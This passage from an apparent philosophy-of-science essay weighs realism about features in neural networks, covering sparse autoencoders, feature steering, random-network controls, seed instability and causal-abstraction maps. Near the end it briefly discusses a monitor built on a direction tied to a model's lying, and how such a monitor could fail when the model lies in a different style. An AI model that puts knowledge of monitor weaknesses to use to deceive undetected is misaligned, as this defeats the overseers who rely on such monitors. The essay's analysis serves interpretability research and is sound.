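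Buijsman and Durán describe a similar view about predictions, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing the output of a reliable model even if the model's workings are opaque. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, a record of success and expert knowledge. Symons and Alvarado demand more for scientific uses, including support from established theory. But even if reliabilism is right, it justifies believing only the model's outputs, and an instrumentalist can believe those too.

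Pizzochero and Ratti think researchers cannot infer that an opaque network represents the world accurately. If the network has captured patterns from the measuring apparatus, such as a hospital's staining method, along with those of the disease, researchers who cannot interpret its internals will struggle to tell the two apart.

Opacity is only part of the difficulty, however. A pathologist who suspects that a network relies on the dye can recolour the images and see whether its answers change, without any access to its internals. Even with full access, a pathologist who finds a node that responds to dark purple patches still has to find out whether the purple comes from the tumour or from the way the laboratory prepared the slide.

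Looking inside helps most when the network uses patterns that nobody has thought to test, which is the problem Boge calls what-opacity. If researchers found that the network used a texture at the edge of the slide, they could check whether the texture had anything to do with cancer.

Rowbottom and colleagues are right that someone can judge a network without examining its internals. But their argument needs an estimate of how often inaccurate networks succeed, and researchers can obtain one directly only by examining the internals of many networks. Scientists could then use what they had learned to draw a conclusion about a similar but opaque network. It is hard to see how the argument could work if every network were opaque.

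### Newton and the Martian

Hooker and Hooker imagine that Newton cannot work out the law of gravity but has a network trained on astronomical data. He compares the network's internal states for different planets and moons. They think he would find a complicated set of numerical relations rather than the inverse-square law. These relations might take hundreds of pages to print, and Newton could not use them as the network could.

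Later experiments partly support this guess. The formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered from their orbit network's force predictions looked nothing like Newton's law. Liu and colleagues did find an accurate encoding of the force in one of their networks, but they already knew what force to look for, and Newton would not have known this before he thought of the law.

Hooker and Hooker then imagine a Martian who is comfortable using the hundreds of pages. If "interpretable" means convenient for creatures with human senses and habits, the Martian's model of gravity is not interpretable, but then interpretability depends as much on us as on the model. Hooker and Hooker ask whether a more objective standard exists but leave the question open.

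Part of the answer depends on what the pages contain. If they listed the strength of the pull at every distance (1 at a distance of 1, 0.25 at 2, about 0.11 at 3, and so on), the Martian would have the inverse-square law in a very long form, and Newton's formula would express the same relation more briefly. If they described only the path of each known planet, the Martian could not use them to predict how a newly discovered comet would move, however easily the Martian could read them. Newton could find out which kind of pages they were by asking the Martian about comets, without reading them.

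Whether the pages match gravity does not depend on who can read them, just as one of Dennett's patterns can be real even if nobody finds it. Opacity, as Humphreys defines it, is relative to a person and a time. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* similarly separates opacity as a property of an AI system from opacity as a feature of a person's situation. The available evidence also depends on the reader, since Newton could judge the pages only by their predictions, while the Martian could also compare each relation in them with the sky.

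On many accounts of scientific representation, a model represents something only when its users interpret its parts. If these accounts are right, the pages represent gravity for the Martian but not for Newton. A realist about the target can accept this if they claim that the structure on the pages matches gravity. But a realist who adopts one of these accounts and says that the network *represents* gravity has to say for whom it does so.

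### Who can inspect networks in 2026

Outsiders can examine some scientific networks closely. Pizzochero and Ratti could measure how far new proteins were from ESM-2's training data because they could read its activations and because the training sequences came from a public database.

They say that the training sets of many popular models, including AlphaFold, are not publicly known. Without knowing the training set, users cannot tell whether a correct answer concerns a new kind of case or a near-copy of a training example. The claim is too strong for AlphaFold2, which its makers trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures. A biologist can search the archive for similar proteins, but the search does not reveal everything about how the makers selected and used the data.

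OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the public use their most capable general-purpose models but do not publish the parameters or the full training data. Their own researchers can read and change the internals, while most other people see only outputs. If a company reports finding a structure inside such a model, outsiders cannot check that the structure is there or that the model uses it. They also cannot be sure whether the answer to a test question was in the training data.

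Some other developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data. Anyone with enough computing power can then look for a reported structure and disable it. But a structure that seems to match the world might still have come from a flaw in the training data, which nobody outside the company has seen.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could challenge the account of the clock and the pizza because Zhong and colleagues had put both trained networks online. If the networks had been private, critics could still have trained new ones and found no clocks among them, but they could not have shown that the original "clock" network contained the same disc as the "pizza" network.

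## Whether the features found inside networks are real

Researchers can amplify or remove a feature by changing a network's activations, then see what happens to the output. If the output changes as they expected, many take this as good evidence that the feature is real. Philosophers of science have made a similar argument about electrons.

### Hacking's criterion

Ian Hacking argued in *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983) that experiments provide the strongest evidence for realism, because experimenters use some unobservable entities as tools. This view is called entity realism, and its slogan is "if you can spray them then they are real". J. J. Thomson measured the mass of the particles coming off a hot cathode in 1897, and Millikan had determined the electron's charge by 1908. As physicists learned more about what electrons do, they became better at building devices that use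 electrons to affect other things. Hacking thought that once physicists could do this systematically, electrons were no longer hypothetical.

Miller explains in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that the physicists Hacking had in mind sprayed electrons to study something else, a weak interaction between particles. They needed only a few "home truths" about electrons, such as their mass, charge and spin. An entity realist can therefore believe in electrons while doubting the full theories about them. Hacking did not extend his realism to black holes or neutrinos.

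Miller finds five possible arguments in Hacking's work. One is a no-miracles argument based on successful manipulation instead of prediction. Another is that experimenters cannot help treating their tools as real. Hacking worried that this might only be a fact about experimenters' psychology, and Miller finds his answer unsatisfactory. The no-miracles version is more promising, but it requires us to know how often a manipulation would seem to succeed if the entity were not there.

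*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers must posit and then discover. Features may be more like the "holes" that engineers use in light-emitting diodes. A hole is a place in a semiconductor where an electron is missing, and when a hole moves, many electrons are actually shifting. Holes pass Hacking's test, so either things that don't exist can pass it or a pattern in the behaviour of other things can be real. A realist about features needs the second to be true, because a feature is at most a pattern in the activity of many nodes.

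### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A network may represent more features than a layer has nodes, which researchers call superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that the directions for different features must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. The network can tolerate this if only a few features are active at a time.

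A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations as a vector h for each piece of text. The autoencoder then does two calculations:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b)

ĥ = W_d z + c

The first encodes h as a much longer list z, with one number for each candidate feature. The second tries to reconstruct h by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_d, each multiplied by its number in z. Training lowers the loss

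‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m),

where m is the number of candidate features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each h with few active features. It could evade the penalty by halving every number in z and doubling the length of every direction, so designers fix the lengths at 1. Some designs, called TopK, replace the penalty with a rule that only the k most active features count.

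Suppose a layer with two nodes has to represent three features: French, law and chemistry. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A French text produces the activations (2, 0). The autoencoder can reconstruct these with an activity of 2 for French and 0 for the others, or with activities of 3, 1 and 1, because the three directions sum to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total activity is 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is the simpler description.

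Suppose a French legal text activates both features at 2, which gives the vector (1, 1.73). An encoder that measures how far this vector extends along each feature's direction, and sets negative results to 0, returns only 1 for French and 1 for law. The method works best when features rarely occur together.

In practice, autoencoders find thousands or millions of features, too many for people to name, so a second language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages.

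### Amplifying and removing features

A description based on passages does not show whether the network uses the feature. To find out, researchers insert the autoencoder into the network at a chosen layer. They encode that layer's activations, clamp one feature (set it to a value they choose), decode the result and let the remaining layers run. Clamping a feature to 0 removes it, and clamping it to a high value amplifies it. In the example with two nodes, clamping the law feature to 3 on the French text would change the activations from (2, 0) to (0.5, 2.6).

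The best-known results come from work that Anthropic published in 2024 on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes one experiment in which the researchers clamped a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activity and asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". In another experiment, amplifying a feature labelled "neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a test of social bias.

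The bridge is good evidence that this direction influences what the model writes about transport, because an arbitrary change to the activations would be unlikely to add a bridge and leave the rest of the answer sensible. But it is one chosen example, so we can't infer from it how often clamping fails. The intervention also pushed the feature far beyond its usual range, and the feature may have a different effect in ordinary use.

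Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with publicly available autoencoders for the model Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also found it hard to distinguish features with similar themes. They therefore doubt that the method is reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Because they had no access to Claude's internals, they had to assume that Llama's features are representative of Claude's.

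Even a reliable intervention supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, information about refusal is available there. If they replace the activations and the model refuses more often, that layer influences refusal on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model.

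Electrons are also harder to manipulate than features. Physicists took decades to learn to control electrons, whereas an engineer can add any list of numbers to a layer in a moment, even a random one, and the output will often change. So being able to change the output by adding a direction is no evidence that the direction is special. The evidence has to come from effects that are specific, predictable and hard to get with other directions. Most steering experiments also only check whether a feature has the right label, which is closer to Thomson's early measurements of electrons than to using electrons to study something else.

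### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. In its simplest demonstration, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with entirely random parameters. They looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and many passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 50 of every 1,000 patterns tested will pass that threshold by chance, and a standard correction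 for multiple tests removes most such findings.

A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than guessing, mainly because the words of a review carry information about its sentiment and a random network scrambles the words without destroying all of that information. The probe shows that sentiment can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network learned to compute it.

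Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues, who used them to find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random parameters. Shi and colleagues describe a related result in which researchers kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values, and it still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests.

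A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature is real, because features from a random network can get one too, though none of this shows that the features of trained networks are unreal. The bridge experiment better distinguishes trained networks from random ones, because a random network writes gibberish and would not give sensible directions across a bridge however its features were clamped.

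### Different seeds, different features

If an autoencoder discovers the features a network really uses, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters.

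The order of the features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, maximizing the pairs' overall similarity. They did this once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. By this fairly generous standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42 percent of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

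Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

A realist might suggest that the network has a huge number of real features and each autoencoder finds a different sample of them. The simplest version of this explanation, in which each run has an independent 42 percent chance of finding any given feature, does not fit what Paulo and Belrose found when they trained seven more autoencoders. Under that version, only about 1 percent of the features in one run would be missing from all eight others, but the actual figure was about 35 percent. A realist could still say that some features are much easier to find than others.

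The instability also depends on the method. Autoencoders trained with the activity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found that over 90 percent of features were shared. Longer training increased agreement, while adding more features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

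Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the network's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of the text. In an artificial case with known true features, different runs found the same small region of the activation space but divided it along different directions, much as two maps of a field can have different grid lines.

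This result preserves much of the realism about networks' internals, but as realism about regions rather than individual features. Structural realists made a similar change when they gave up realism about the nature of light and kept it for the equations that describe light. Good performance also does not guarantee agreement on the features themselves, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

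### A map from any network to any algorithm

Some researchers try to identify a network's whole algorithm instead of separate features, usually through causal abstraction. Suppose they think a network that adds three numbers first computes the sum of the first two. They run it on 1 + 2 + 4 and on 3 + 5 + 1, then copy the activations thought to hold the sum 3 + 5 from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now output 8 + 4 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the expected answer is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

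To make a swap, researchers need a map that identifies where the activations hold each variable. They usually restrict themselves to linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activation space but not bend it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if nonlinear maps are allowed, a map exists from any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

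The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then do the computation itself, by recovering the input from the activations, calculating the algorithm's variable, and producing new activations that lead to the required output. This is a version of Newman's objection to structural realism, that a match is guaranteed when nothing limits the choice of relation.

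Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". With non-linear maps, language models with random parameters reached 100 percent accuracy on the swaps, although they could not do the task. On a different task, comparing pairs of items, random networks scored above 80 percent.

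One finding helps the realist. As a language model trained, it needed simpler and simpler maps to reach perfect accuracy. We would expect this if training gradually built something like the algorithm into the network, so that the map had to supply less of it.

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation, because networks often contain several parts that can each produce the same output. Imagine an output that switches on when it receives at least 3, and two nodes that each send it 3. The output switches off only if both nodes are disabled. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that produces the behaviour could report either node. That node would be sufficient, but it would be wrong to claim that the network depends on it alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and suggests that it is common in large networks. It cites exhaustive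 searches of very small networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

This kind of disagreement is less damaging to realism than the fact that a network can be mapped to any algorithm. Both nodes in the example are real and both work, so a longer explanation could mention both. But if a map does the network's calculation itself, it gives us no reason to believe that the network contains the algorithm.

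### How researchers could make the tests stricter

Researchers can guard against dead salmon, the false discoveries that an analysis would also produce on a random network, by running every analysis on a random network too and counting only what the trained network adds. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, some discoveries disappear and others shrink considerably. Researchers can also randomise only one part of a network, or compare it with an earlier stage of its training, depending on what they want to rule out. But these comparisons can't show which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained network better than a random one.

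Researchers can respond to the proof about maps by allowing only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues agree that this blocks the trivial result, but note that it assumes networks store information linearly. Evidence is growing that they sometimes do not. If researchers allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They could partly address this by giving trained and random networks maps of equal complexity and comparing the scores. This would show how much of the success comes from the map, though not which level of complexity is right.

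Another proposal changes the definition of a feature. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) note that a direction can separate two kinds of input perfectly in one layer while a later layer ignores the difference. They therefore look for features in vectors they call centroids. To calculate one, they work out how much a small change in each input to part of the network would change each output, then add up each input's effects across all the outputs. A direction that later calculations ignore contributes nothing. In a test with coloured pictures of clothes, using centroids made them less likely to mistake an unused colour for a feature. However, the sum misses a change that raises one output by 1 and lowers another by 1, because the two effects cancel.

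Researchers can also decompose the parameters instead of the activations, by splitting a trained weight matrix into simpler components. Shi and colleagues include these methods in their survey. This approach appeals to realists because the parameters, unlike the activations, don't depend on the text the network is processing. But some matrices can be split in more than one way. A matrix that doubles every vector in a plane is the sum of a part that doubles the east–west component and a part that doubles the north–south component. It could be split equally well along any other pair of perpendicular directions.

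The remaining option is to stop claiming that features are a network's true units. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a single correct division exists, would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers predict, intervene and understand causes. This is sensible when a larger autoencoder splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, since the broad and narrow features can all be real. It is less satisfying when two decompositions imply different results for the same intervention, because then at least one of them is wrong.

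### Full understanding or usefulness

Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have argued over whether to keep aiming for a full understanding of networks or settle for useful methods. Their dispute over features resembles the one between realists and instrumentalists over electrons.

On the realist side, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that a network's internal structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. The explanation they extract must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The paper admits that this project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

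Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a whole system works, since nobody can test every input. For example, CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Nobody had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers could explain it after they found that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

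The opposing view is called pragmatic interpretability. Joshi and colleagues describe it as a shift, proposed in 2025, from explaining a model's behaviour through its internals to making progress on measurable goals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view. It describes the search for one true algorithm as a type of scientific realism, and proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and judging it by how well it answers the questions researchers care about. Ronge and colleagues likewise recommend focusing on reliably predicting and controlling outputs.

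Pragmatists doubt that any one way of grouping a network's activations is the one the network itself uses, because there is evidence that many groupings work. They can still accept every measured activation, and accept that clamping a direction makes a model write about a bridge. Their doubt therefore does not depend on what people can observe, unlike van Fraassen's doubts about electrons.

The practical disagreement is about new situations. Suppose a company monitors a direction that was active whenever a model lied in 1,000 test conversations. A pragmatist might be content to use it. But if the direction merely responds to something the tests had in common, such as their style, the monitor may fail when the model lies in another style. If the model needs that direction to lie, the monitor is more likely to keep working. So a pragmatist who wants a dependable monitor has to care about how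 the network really works, at least in this respect. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that causal inference can help specify when success on a measurable goal should carry over to new cases.

That argument does not require a complete or unique list of features. Even the CLIP example, which Kästner and Crook use to support understanding whole systems, involved finding one important fact about some neurons. Realism about particular causes inside a network therefore has better support than realism about a single true decomposition. Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to state this modest view, which is that the evidence fits several explanations equally well and researchers should claim only what those explanations have in common.

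### What an intervention leaves open

Suppose a feature passes every test: autoencoders with different seeds find it, random networks lack it, and amplifying or removing it has the expected effects. These results would make a strong case for realism about the network's internals, but the interventions would provide no evidence that the feature matches anything in the part of the world the network models.

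For example, amplifying a tumour network's feature for dark purple patches could make the network classify healthy slides as cancerous, whether the purple usually came from cancer cells or from the laboratory's dye. A feature could also change the output because it is an artefact of the kind Buckner compared to a lens flare. A materials network might have a feature that tracks a systematic error in its training data, and clamping that feature would reliably change the predicted energy.

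Hacking's argument does not have this gap, because physicists who use electrons to affect something else in nature are changing what they study. When researchers amplify a feature in a network that predicts the energies of molecules, the prediction changes but the molecules do not. The experiment manipulates something that may be a representation, without settling what it represents. Neuroscientists face a related question about the brain. In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson (2025) resists the idea that representations have become more than posits of a theory.

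To connect a feature with molecules, chemists would have to change the molecules themselves. They could replace one atom with another, measure the new energy in a laboratory, and check whether the feature's activity had changed to match. If the network predicted correctly only when the feature followed the change in the molecule, they would have evidence about both the network and the molecules.
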